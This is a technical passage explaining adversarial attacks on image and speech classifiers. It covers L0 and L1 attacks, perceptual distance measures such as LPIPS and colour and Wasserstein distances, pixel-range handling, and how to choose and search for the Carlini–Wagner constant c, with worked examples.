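Carlini and Wagner report that freezing the pixel with the smallest change, though simpler, gave an L0 distance 1.5 times as high as scoring pixels by their contribution. A small change can matter a great deal if the classifier is sensitive to that pixel. For example, the four-pixel linear classifier from the previous section has weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a gap of 0.8 to close. If the pixels start at 0.95, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the L2 solution raises them by 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first pixel changes least because it reaches its limit of 1, yet it contributes 0.2 to closing the gap, twice as much as the third or the fourth. If the attacker freezes it, all three remaining pixels have to rise to their limits. Scoring by contribution freezes the third and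 fourth pixels instead, and the attacker can close the gap by raising only the first two, by 0.05 and 0.3.

The printed scoring rule needs a correction too. It freezes the pixel with the lowest product of gradient and change, but a change that lowers f has a negative product, so the rule as printed would freeze the most useful pixel first. The published implementation (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) multiplies the absolute values instead. It also takes the gradient of the whole weighted sum, not of f alone, and can freeze several pixels per round, up to 9 on an MNIST image and 90 on a 299 × 299 ImageNet image.

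Freezing pixels in groups saves time, and so does starting each run from the previous solution, which is usually close to the next one. With these shortcuts, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack took about as long as a single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it was much slower on ImageNet. The loop never unfreezes a pixel, so it can't correct an early mistake. Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)".

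### A smooth substitute for L0

A later attack replaces the count with a function that does have useful derivatives. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, approximate L0 by

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small constant, set to 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum and a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, so both count as nearly one changed value. A change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. A smaller σ would bring the sum closer to the true count, but the function would then be flat almost everywhere, like L0 itself.

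The attack minimises this approximate count divided by the number of input values d, plus an untargeted margin loss. (The loss also includes a constant 1 while the image is still correctly classified, which doesn't affect the gradient.) The attack doesn't search for c. Because the count is divided by d, the margin loss has a fixed relative weight of d, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

A fixed weight works here because the margin loss is zero while the image is misclassified. Only the approximate count then has a gradient, so the attack reduces the number of changed values until the image is correctly classified again. Dividing the count by d makes its gradient tiny, but the attack rescales every gradient so that its largest component is 1, which keeps the steps from becoming too small.

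Very small changes add almost nothing to the smooth count. When Cinà and colleagues tested the attack's components separately, using the smooth count alone led the attack to change every input value slightly. The full attack therefore sets all changes below a sparsity threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the current image is adversarial and falls whenever it isn't. These adjustments shrink with the step size, and the attack keeps the sparsest adversarial example it has found.

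Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other L0 attacks, giving each attack up to 1,000 iterations. The table shows the median number of changed values and the average time per image for four of their models. FMN is a fast gradient attack that works with several norms. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

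| Model attacked | FMN | Brendel & Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 26 (0.59 s) | 16 (4.68 s) | 11 (0.73 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 52 (0.24 s) | 34 (5.28 s) | 32 (0.43 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 (0.73 s) | 7 (232 s) | 5 (1.18 s) |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 58 (4.28 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.72 s) |

All three attacks succeeded on every image for these models. σ-zero changed the fewest values on each model and took only a little longer than FMN. On the L1-trained model, it changed a median of 32 values and Brendel & Bethge changed 34, so its advantage there is mostly speed. When the Brendel & Bethge attack wasn't given a misclassified image to start from, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images for the first model.

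σ-zero also did well against attacks with a fixed L0 budget, with the best success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the exception, the difference was small.

These counts can't be compared with Carlini and Wagner's because Cinà and colleagues count each colour channel separately and accept any wrong class, while Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels and aim for a chosen class. The comparison also left out Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, so the results don't show how much the smooth approximation improves on elimination.

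### L1: shrinking small changes to zero

L1 pulls every changed value towards zero with the same strength, however small the change. It therefore favours sparse perturbations, because values that contribute little to the attack keep shrinking. However, plain gradient descent tends to overshoot zero. If the L1 pull moves a value by 0.01 per step, a change of 0.004 becomes −0.006, then 0.004 again, and so on.

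Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, solve this with a method from statistics. Their elastic-net attack adds an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The weight β controls how strongly the attack favours sparse changes, and β = 0 gives the original L2 problem. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step on the two smooth terms, f and squared L2, and then handles L1 by soft-thresholding. This shrinks each pixel's change by β, or sets it to zero if its size is β or less. With β = 0.001, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.049 and a change of 0.0007 becomes 0. The same operation clips the pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

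In the textbook form of this algorithm, the amount of shrinkage is β times the step size, but Chen and colleagues shrink by β itself. With their initial step size of 0.01, this corresponds to an L1 weight 100 times the one in their objective, so their values of β do not reflect the true balance between L1 and L2.

Chen and colleagues also tried keeping Carlini and Wagner's tanh change of variables and simply adding the L1 term. On MNIST with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distance only from 22.5 to 22.3, whereas with soft-thresholding it fell from 22.6 to 13.6. They call the tanh version insensitive to β, although on CIFAR-10 its average L1 distance fell from 13.6 to 11.5. They attribute the insensitivity to gradient descent, which they say is inefficient when the function has kinks, as L1 does at zero.

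Lowering the L1 distance increased the distances in the other norms. On ImageNet, when the attack kept the successful example with the lowest L1 distance, the average L1 distance was 40.9, against 232 for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. But the L2 distance rose from 0.71 to 1.60 and the largest change from 0.03 to 0.29. Raising β further doesn't always lower the L1 distance. On CIFAR-10 the average fell to about 5.2 at β = 0.005 but rose again to 6.6 at β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking.

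L1 is also a rough substitute for L0. In Cinà and colleagues' comparison on the ordinary ResNet-18, the elastic-net attack changed a median of 460 values, while σ-zero changed 5.

The attack did expose a weakness in networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. Croce and Hein tested it on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 12. It reduced the accuracy of a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks from 88.7% to 12.5%, and that of a similarly trained network from Carmon and colleagues from 90.3% to 26.2%. Even these results overstated the networks' robustness, since Croce and Hein's own collection of L1 attacks reduced accuracy to 4.9% and 8.3%.

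### Projecting onto an L1 budget and the pixel limits

Part of Croce and Hein's improvement came from handling the pixel limits correctly. Their attack has a fixed L1 budget, so after each step it must return to the set of images that are within that budget and have valid pixels. Earlier L1 attacks did this in two stages, first projecting onto the L1 ball (the set of all perturbations within the budget) and then clipping the pixels.

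Clipping after projecting onto the L1 ball can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.25, and a gradient step proposes raising them by 0.6 and 0.2. The nearest point in the L1 ball is (0.25, 0), which puts the whole budget on the first pixel. That pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0) and leaves 0.15 of the budget unused.

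The exact projection enforces both limits together. It subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every proposed change, sets any negative results to zero, and caps each at the largest change its pixel allows. It chooses λ so that the total equals the budget, or uses λ = 0 if the capped changes already fit within it. In the example, λ is 0.05. The first change is still capped at 0.1, the second becomes 0.15, and the attack uses its whole budget. This is soft-thresholding again, except that the budget determines the amount of shrinkage.

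Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, uses strictly less, so it cannot reach some permitted images. The exact projection takes essentially no more time, since both methods need a number of operations proportional to d log d. In their tests, the exact projection improved almost every attack, although the gain for the older ones was slight.

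The problem affects only some norms. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, as the pixel range does, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection. For L2, the two-stage method is not exact in general, but the usual budgets are small, so pixels reach the ends of their range less often.

Even with an exact projection, the search is difficult because the strongest L1 perturbations tend to lie on the edges and corners of the permitted set, and descent can take many iterations to find them. Croce and Hein therefore run the first 30% of the iterations with three times the perturbation budget, the next 30% with twice the budget, and the rest with the actual budget. After each of the first two phases, they project the result onto the next, smaller set.

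### Keeping pixels in range

Pixel limits are the only constraint on attacks without a budget. Carlini and Wagner's three ways of enforcing these limits fail in different situations.

Projected gradient descent clips pixel values after each step. This is harmless when each step depends only on the current gradient, as in σ-zero. With momentum, a pixel that was rising by 0.05 per step when it reached 1 may stay there for several steps after the gradient has reversed.

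Clipping inside the objective avoids this, but a pixel can get stuck outside the valid range. The classifier receives 1 whether the variable is 1.3 or 1.2, so the gradient of f with respect to that variable is zero, even though lowering it to 0.8 might help.

The tanh change of variables removes the flat region outside the range, but it makes pixels near the limits slow to move. The derivative of a pixel value p with respect to the search variable w is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 at 0.99. For a fully black or white pixel, w would be infinite, so implementations first move such pixels slightly inside the range. The Foolbox version of the L∞ attack multiplies by 0.999999, which puts a black pixel at w ≈ −7.25. If the optimiser moves w by 0.01 per step, the black pixel needs about 600 steps to reach 0.1, while a mid-grey pixel changes by the same amount in about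 20. This could matter on MNIST, where most of the background is black.

Carlini and Wagner use the tanh method in their final attacks. It suits squared L2, but it rules out soft-thresholding, because shrinking w by a fixed amount doesn't shrink the pixel's change by a fixed amount.

### Rounding to 256 levels

All these attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but the levels in a stored image are 1/255 apart. If a pixel starts on one of these levels and changes by less than half that distance, rounding restores its original value.

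Rounding hardly matters for large perturbations. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, and Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects whether it succeeds. JSMA avoids the issue by setting pixels only to 0 or 255. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack is much more sensitive to rounding. On ImageNet, its average perturbation for a random target is just under half a level per value, so rounding would erase the whole change if it were spread evenly. Real perturbations are uneven, so the larger changes survive, but the rounded image may no longer fool the classifier.

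When rounding makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search over images with whole-number pixel values, changing one value by one step at a time. They report that this search never failed.

Rounding also limits how small an L∞ distance can be. A stored image that differs from the original must differ by at least one level somewhere, so no valid perturbation has an L∞ size below 1/255. Carlini and Wagner's average distance for the easiest ImageNet targets is at this limit.

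## Distances meant to match human perception

Attackers usually keep the Lp distance small so that people won't notice the change. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. If they are right, people may notice a change that stays within an Lp budget, and the budget may exclude changes that people wouldn't notice.

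### Where Lp distance and visibility disagree

A slight shift or rotation barely alters how a photograph looks, but it changes almost every pixel value. Sharif and colleagues cite two CIFAR-10 images that fooled a classifier after small transformations like these. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87. An attack that keeps to the usual budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ cannot find such images.

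Noise causes a similar problem. In an MNIST example from Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), L0, L1 and L2 all rate a noisy copy of a digit as further from the original than some digits of other classes. Under L0, the closest pair of different digits differs in only 63 of 784 pixels. L∞ handles this example better, because turning one digit into another changes some pixels almost completely. Lp norms also treat all pixels alike, but pixels on edges matter more to people than other pixels do (*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, 2022).

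Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small Lp distance guarantees that images look alike. They recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and ran a separate study for each of L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and saw only one kind: unaltered images, adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, or images altered to mislead both people and the classifier.

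For L0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. The edits altered 4.48% of pixels on average, slightly less than the 4.90% that JSMA changed to fool only the classifier. For L2 and L∞, Sharif and colleagues used gradient descent on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They steered one set towards high structural similarity (SSIM, a standard measure of perceived image quality) and the other towards low similarity, at the same Lp distance. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

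| Norm and dataset | Distance | Unaltered | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most convincing, because changing about 35 pixels was typical for attacks of the time. The L2 distance of 6, however, is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people, and they don't claim that earlier adversarial examples were visible.

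The study also measures recognition, which is different from noticing a change. A participant can label a speckled frog correctly and still see the speckles. If people read an altered 3 as an 8, a classifier that outputs "8" has arguably made no mistake, and counting that output as an error makes the classifier look less robust than it is.

SSIM does not reliably match human perception. Sharif and colleagues report that an image of a horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 against a slightly transformed copy. But a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, and 0.87 against a version with added noise.

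*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. Pixel norms, SSIM, the earth mover's distance and distances between network features all failed to match these judgements. The L3 norm, which attacks rarely use, came closest, but the judgements still varied considerably around it.

### Colour distance

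An Lp norm gives a change of ten brightness levels in green the same weight as a change of ten levels in blue, but the human eye is not equally sensitive to the two. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) demonstrate this in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* using a patch of solid bright green. Noise of up to 15 levels is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue channel.

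They measure the difference with CIEDE2000, an international standard formula. It compares the lightness, vividness and hue of two colours, using weights that come from large studies of human vision. Zhao and colleagues compute this difference ΔE for every pixel, take the L2 norm of the results, and put it in place of L2 in Carlini and Wagner's attack:

minimise ‖ΔE(x, x + δ)‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

They also built an alternating version without c. Each step lowers the classification loss if the image is not yet adversarial, and reduces the colour distance if it is. The table gives averages for 1,000 photographs and the Inception v3 classifier, with a target class for each image. Every attack succeeded on every image.

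| Attack | Iterations | L2 | Largest change (levels out of 255) | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| Same attack, colour distance | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| Alternating, colour distance | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

The colour attacks change pixel values more, but place the changes where the formula predicts that people will notice them less. Colour distance is harder to minimise, though. With only 3 × 100 iterations, using it in Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the average colour distance from 160 to 150, while the L2 distance more than doubled.

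Viewers may not see the improvement. These photographs are 299 × 299 pixels, so a colour distance of 114 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 0.38 per pixel, and 57 to 0.19. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1. Both attacks produce differences below that level on average, although individual pixels may exceed it.

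Zhao and colleagues say the advantage may be slight when perturbations are small. It should matter more when the attacker demands a large lead for the wrong class. In untargeted attacks with κ = 40, the colour distance was 242 for the L2 attack and 115 for the alternating one, or 0.81 and 0.39 per pixel. In their sample images at this setting, the colour attacks look cleaner, especially in smooth areas of strong colour. Neither kind of attack hides changes well in smooth areas of weak colour. Zhao and colleagues relied on these samples and did not test viewers.

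An option that needs less computation is L2 distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which straight-line distance approximates perceived difference. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses this distance and also keeps changes out of smoothly textured regions. Zhao and colleagues think CIELAB distance matches human vision less closely than CIEDE2000 does.

### Distance between network features

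Colour formulas compare pixels one by one and ignore shapes and textures. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it as follows:

1. Pass an image through a convolutional network and record the outputs of each internal layer.
2. At every position in a layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
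3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x). The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ).

Projected gradient descent is harder with LPIPS than with L2. Finding the best step means solving a large system of equations that involves the derivatives of φ, and the projection has no exact formula. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate both operations in one attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent. Their Lagrangian Perceptual Attack instead maximises a margin loss minus a penalty:

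margin(x + δ) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The Lagrangian attack uses a penalty that is zero within the budget ε, and adjusts the penalty's weight λ to find an adversarial example within that budget. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier trained against L2 attacks kept 22.0% accuracy under the projected attack but only 0.5% under the Lagrangian one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested visibility directly. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, saw an original photograph and an attacked version in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. They then said whether the images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven kinds of attack, including L2, L∞, spatial distortion and recolouring. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs "different".

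LPIPS matched these answers well when AlexNet, an early image classifier, supplied the features, with a correlation of 0.94. Even an untrained network gave a better match than L2. But Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages for each attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of changes to a single image. This may partly explain why the 2019 study of just-noticeable differences was less favourable to network features.

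For a given level of visibility, both LPIPS attacks were more successful than L2 attacks, which were the most successful of the five older kinds. At budgets with roughly equal visibility, the L2-trained classifier kept 41.0% accuracy under L2 attacks and 0.5% under the Lagrangian attack. Nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 attacks were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack.

### When the measure is itself a network

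LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool. An attacker who minimises it may therefore find images whose measured distance is small only because the measurement is wrong. Sharif and colleagues quote an early remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples are "particularly disappointing" because researchers had been using distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance.

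Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring because it included images from both of their own attacks, which optimise against LPIPS. But learned measures make mistakes on simple transformations. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) found that existing metrics react to shifts too small for people to see. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several metrics with human thresholds for shifts, rotations, scaling and lighting changes, and none matched people on all four. On most datasets, the metrics were less sensitive than people to scaling, so they could rate a visible change as small.

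An attacker can ask people to judge similarity instead of using a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), a person looks at up to 20 candidate images and picks the five closest to the original, and an evolutionary search uses these choices to generate the next candidates. Each image takes several rounds of human judgement, so the method is impractical for testing a classifier on thousands of images.

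### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into another. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) scale each image so that its total brightness is 1. They multiply each amount of brightness moved by the number of pixels it travels, and the distance is the smallest possible sum of these products.

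Suppose a bright pixel holds 10% of an image's brightness and the pixels around it are black. Moving that brightness to the next pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, while moving it ten pixels away gives a distance of 1. The L2 distance is the same in both cases. Shifting a whole MNIST digit by one pixel also gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, because all of its brightness moves by one pixel. Wong and colleagues fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on 94% of images with changes limited to this distance.

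The perturbations look different too. On MNIST they follow the strokes of the digit, while L∞ perturbations also speckle the background. Wong and colleagues say that L2 perturbations lack this structure as well. This difference is expected because their attack can only move existing brightness, by at most two pixels in each direction, so black areas away from the strokes stay black. Wong and colleagues judged the images by eye. The only evidence here from human participants is the 2019 behavioural study, in which the earth mover's distance was one of the measures that failed to match people's judgements.

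Enforcing a Wasserstein limit takes a lot of computation, because an exact projection means choosing how much brightness to move between every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues approximate the projection with a method based on Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the table of movements. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, one projection takes 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each, so the projections in an attack with the maximum of 400 steps would take four to five minutes.

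The approximation also weakens the attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the projected images leave much of the budget unused. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues' attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, but reduced the accuracy of a classifier with proven robustness to small L∞ changes only from 66% to 61%. Some of the second classifier's apparent robustness may be due to the weak attack.

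### Loudness in speech attacks

For speech, *Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measures a perturbation by its loudness in decibels relative to the recording. At −20 decibels, the added noise has a tenth of the recording's amplitude and a hundredth of its power.

Decibels express a perturbation's size on a familiar scale but don't model hearing. For any one recording, ranking perturbations by average power gives the same order as ranking them by L2 norm, and ranking them by peak amplitude gives the same order as L∞. An attack that minimises decibels therefore seeks the same perturbation as one that minimises the corresponding norm. A single figure for the whole clip also doesn't distinguish noise that coincides with loud speech from noise in a pause, which is easier to hear.

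Carlini and Wagner concede that the decibel measure may not be perfect, but argue that a small enough perturbation will be inaudible, and invite readers to listen to their examples. *FAAG* (2022), which presents a faster speech attack, however, says it is always hard to judge from decibels whether people can hear the change.

Other speech attacks limit the L∞ norm of the change. *WaveGuard* (2021) lists maximum changes between 100 and 400 in earlier work, and calls a change of 500 "fairly perceptible". Its own attack starts with a limit of 500 and lowers it by a fifth after every success.

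*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) found that people transcribed attacked recordings more accurately than speech-to-text systems did. This shows that the words remained intelligible, though listeners may still have noticed the noise.

### The case for keeping Lp norms

Goodfellow criticises some Lp norms but notes that they are easy to compute and to analyse mathematically. Shirian and colleagues add that norm budgets allow reproducible comparisons between attacks and models. Perceptual distances make such comparisons harder. An LPIPS value depends on the network that supplies the features, and Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes use the attacked classifier itself, in which case each classifier has its own measure. Zhao and colleagues report a colour distance summed over pixels, so it tends to be larger for larger images.

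An Lp test can also be useful without being a good model of vision. If a classifier changes its answer when no pixel has moved by more than one brightness level, it has a defect, whatever the best measure of similarity turns out to be. On this view, resistance to small Lp changes is a minimum requirement that researchers can state exactly. Sharif and colleagues used much larger L2 and L∞ distances, so their results don't refute this.

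The argument works only for failures, however, because a classifier that passes an Lp test may still fail on changes that people find no easier to see, as the L2-trained classifier did under the LPIPS attack. Lp tests also miss shifts and rotations, and widening the Lp budget to include them would admit images that people see as something else.

Researchers can keep the norm as the budget and report perceptual distances alongside it, as Shirian and colleagues do in their 2026 study of L1 attacks. On ResNet-50, capping the change to each pixel value lowered both LPIPS and DISTS, another distance based on network features. They take this as evidence of lower measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the change. Sharif and colleagues recommend testing visibility with human subjects.

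## Choosing the constant c

For any distance metric, the constant c sets how much extra distance the attack accepts for a given fall in the objective. The four-pixel linear classifier used earlier shows how large c has to be. Its target logit is 0.8 behind, and raising the pixels narrows this gap at the rates w = (4, 2, 1, 1).

With squared L2 distance and the margin loss, the attack minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0.8 − w·δ, 0)

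While the gap is open, the gradient of this sum is 2δ − c·w, which is zero at δ = (c/2)·w. That perturbation narrows the gap by 11c. At c = 0.05 it narrows the gap by only 0.55, less than the required 0.8, so the attack fails. The gap closes when c reaches 2 · 0.8/22, or 0.073, and the perturbation then has a length of 0.171, the smallest that closes the gap. A larger c does not change the solution, because the margin loss is zero beyond the boundary, leaving only the distance to minimise.

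If the distance isn't squared, a step of length r in the direction of w adds r to the distance and lowers the objective by 4.69r, where 4.69 is the length of w. The step lowers the sum only if c is above 1/4.69, or 0.213. Below that value the best perturbation is zero, and above it the solution jumps to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner derive the same condition for networks, where c must exceed 1 divided by the size of the objective's gradient at the original image for the attack to make any progress. The condition doesn't apply to their final L2 attack, which squares the distance. Squared distance has a slope of zero at the original image, so any positive c moves the image a little.

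The L2 term is squared partly because this gives a smooth gradient, but it also changes which values of c work. If the gap were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the threshold for squared L2 would double to 0.145, while the threshold for plain L2 would stay at 0.213.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the logits and pixels. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no label, but it makes both w and the gap 100 times larger, so the threshold falls to 0.00073 for squared L2 and 0.0021 for plain L2. Defensive distillation has roughly this effect on a network's logits. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.073 to about 4,700 for squared L2 and from 0.213 to 54 for plain L2. Perceptron, a robustness-testing library (Baidu, 2019), avoids this by dividing the squared distance by the square of the pixel range. A setting such as "c = 1" therefore means little unless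 the norm, whether it is squared, the pixel scale and the size of the logits are also known.

### When some c gives the right answer

Carlini and Wagner claim without proof that, for some c, the weighted sum and the constrained problem have the same optimal solution. Whether this is true depends on the objective function.

A perturbation that stops short of the boundary is smaller than the smallest successful perturbation, but it leaves the objective above zero. The successful perturbation has the lower sum only if c times the remaining objective is greater than the difference in distance. So c must be larger than the difference in distance divided by the remaining objective, for every perturbation that stops short.

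In the linear example with plain L2, stopping halfway to the boundary saves a distance of 0.085 and leaves an objective of 0.4. The ratio of distance saved to objective left is 0.213, and it is the same at any stopping point before the boundary. With squared L2, the ratio is 0.055 at the halfway point and rises towards 0.073 near the boundary. The upper limits of the two ratios, 0.213 and 0.073, are the thresholds found above.

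If the ratio has no upper limit, no value of c works. This can happen when the objective flattens out near the boundary. Suppose an attack changes one pixel, the label flips at δ = 0.3, and the objective up to that point is (0.3 − δ)². The sum δ² + c · (0.3 − δ)² is lowest at δ = 0.3c/(1 + c), which is 0.27 for c = 9 and 0.297 for c = 99, and stays below 0.3 however large c is.

The margin loss of a ReLU network can't flatten out gradually like this, because the logits consist of a finite number of linear pieces. For such a network, the claim is correct whenever an adversarial example exists, and every c above the threshold works, even if the problem isn't convex.

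The claim holds only if the objective stops falling at the boundary. The table gives the length of the best perturbation in the linear example with and without the cut-off at zero, ignoring the pixel limits.

| c | Squared L2, cut-off | Plain L2, cut-off | Squared L2, no cut-off | Plain L2, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 (fails) | 0 (fails) | 0.117 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0 (fails) | 0.235 | 0 (fails) |
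| 0.3 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.704 | no limit |

Without the cut-off, squared L2 gives the smallest successful perturbation at only one value of c, and any larger value makes the perturbation larger than necessary. With plain L2, increasing c makes the perturbation jump from zero to as large as the pixel limits allow.

On a network, an objective that keeps falling can rule out the right answer even when the distance is squared. Suppose the attacker can reach three images:

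- The original has a distance of 0 and an objective of 1.
- An image just across the boundary has a squared distance of 0.09 and an objective of 0.
- An image far inside the wrong class has a squared distance of 0.25 and an objective of −2.

The weighted sums for the three images are c, 0.09 and 0.25 − 2c. The second image has the lowest sum only if c is both above 0.09 and below 0.08, so no value of c works. Cutting the objective off at zero raises the third sum to 0.25, and then any c above 0.09 selects the second image.

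The cross-entropy of the target class has no cut-off either, so an attack that minimises it depends on finding c accurately.

### Why a large c still hurts

Setting c to a very large value, such as a million, can work badly even if every c above the threshold gives the same optimum, because gradient descent doesn't always find that optimum. According to Carlini and Wagner, a large c often makes the first steps "overly-greedy", meaning that they reduce the objective as fast as possible without regard to the distance.

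In the linear example with c = 100, the objective pulls on the first pixel with a strength of 400. The distance term pulls it back with a strength of only 0.29, even when the image has reached the boundary. This imbalance does not harm the direction here, because a linear objective falls fastest in the direction of the nearest boundary point.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the descent path, so the path can bend and cross the boundary far from the nearest point. Once the image has crossed, the margin loss is zero and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original until it meets the boundary again. Descent can then move it along the boundary to a closer point, but it tends to settle at the closest point in that neighbourhood, although a much smaller perturbation may exist elsewhere.

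The Adam optimiser can make this worse because it divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. With its usual settings, that average stays high for hundreds of steps after the objective has produced a gradient of size 400. A gradient of size 0.29 then produces only tiny steps, so an image that has overshot the boundary returns slowly.

When c is only just large enough for the attack to succeed, the gradients of the distance and the objective are closer in size. According to Carlini and Wagner, a small c helps because gradient descent then reduces both terms together instead of reducing one first.

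"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested the margin loss on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. Good values for this network were therefore roughly between 0.1 and 1, but dividing its logits by 100 would move that range to between 10 and 100.

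Carlini and Wagner add that other objectives gave similar curves, but at least one must have behaved differently over this range, since it needed an average c of a million. For some objectives, no fixed c works well throughout the descent.

### Searching for c

The threshold differs between images and between target classes, so the attack has to search for c each time. Carlini and Wagner use what they call a modified binary search. Baidu's implementation, which is based on Carlini's own code, works as follows:

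1. Set c to 0.01 and run gradient descent from the original image for up to 1,000 steps.
2. If no step produced an adversarial example, multiply c by 10 and start again from the original image.
3. After the first success, try the midpoint between the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has succeeded. If none has failed, use zero as the lower end.
4. Continue until the rounds run out (five by default), and return the closest adversarial example from any step of any round.

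In the linear example with squared L2, and assuming that each descent reaches its optimum, the search proceeds like this:

| Round | c | Gap closed (out of 0.8) | Result | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | fails | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | succeeds | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.605 | fails | 0.0775 |
| 4 | 0.0775 | 0.8 | succeeds | 0.0663 |
| 5 | 0.0663 | 0.729 | fails | – |

Five rounds narrow the threshold to between 0.0663 and 0.0775, and its exact value is 0.0727. For a linear classifier, the last three rounds do not improve the result, since c = 0.1 already gives the best perturbation. On a network, the smaller c in round 4 might lead to a closer adversarial example.

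The search assumes that if one value of c fails, all smaller values fail too. Gradient descent on a network does not guarantee this. If a run gets stuck at c = 0.1, the search moves on to larger values and never tries 0.05, even if it would have worked.

A short search can also run out of rounds before c is large enough. According to Baidu's documentation, the starting value of c is unimportant if the number of rounds is large. With five rounds it matters, because the largest value the search can reach is 100. Dividing the linear classifier's logits by 10,000 leaves every label unchanged but raises the threshold to 727, so all five rounds fail. The classifier then looks robust, although it is just as easy to fool as before.

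For L0 and L∞, Carlini and Wagner double c until the attack succeeds, starting from a very low value such as 0.0001. They give up if c passes a fixed limit, such as 10 billion. With the same threshold of 0.0727, the eleventh run would succeed at c = 0.1024.

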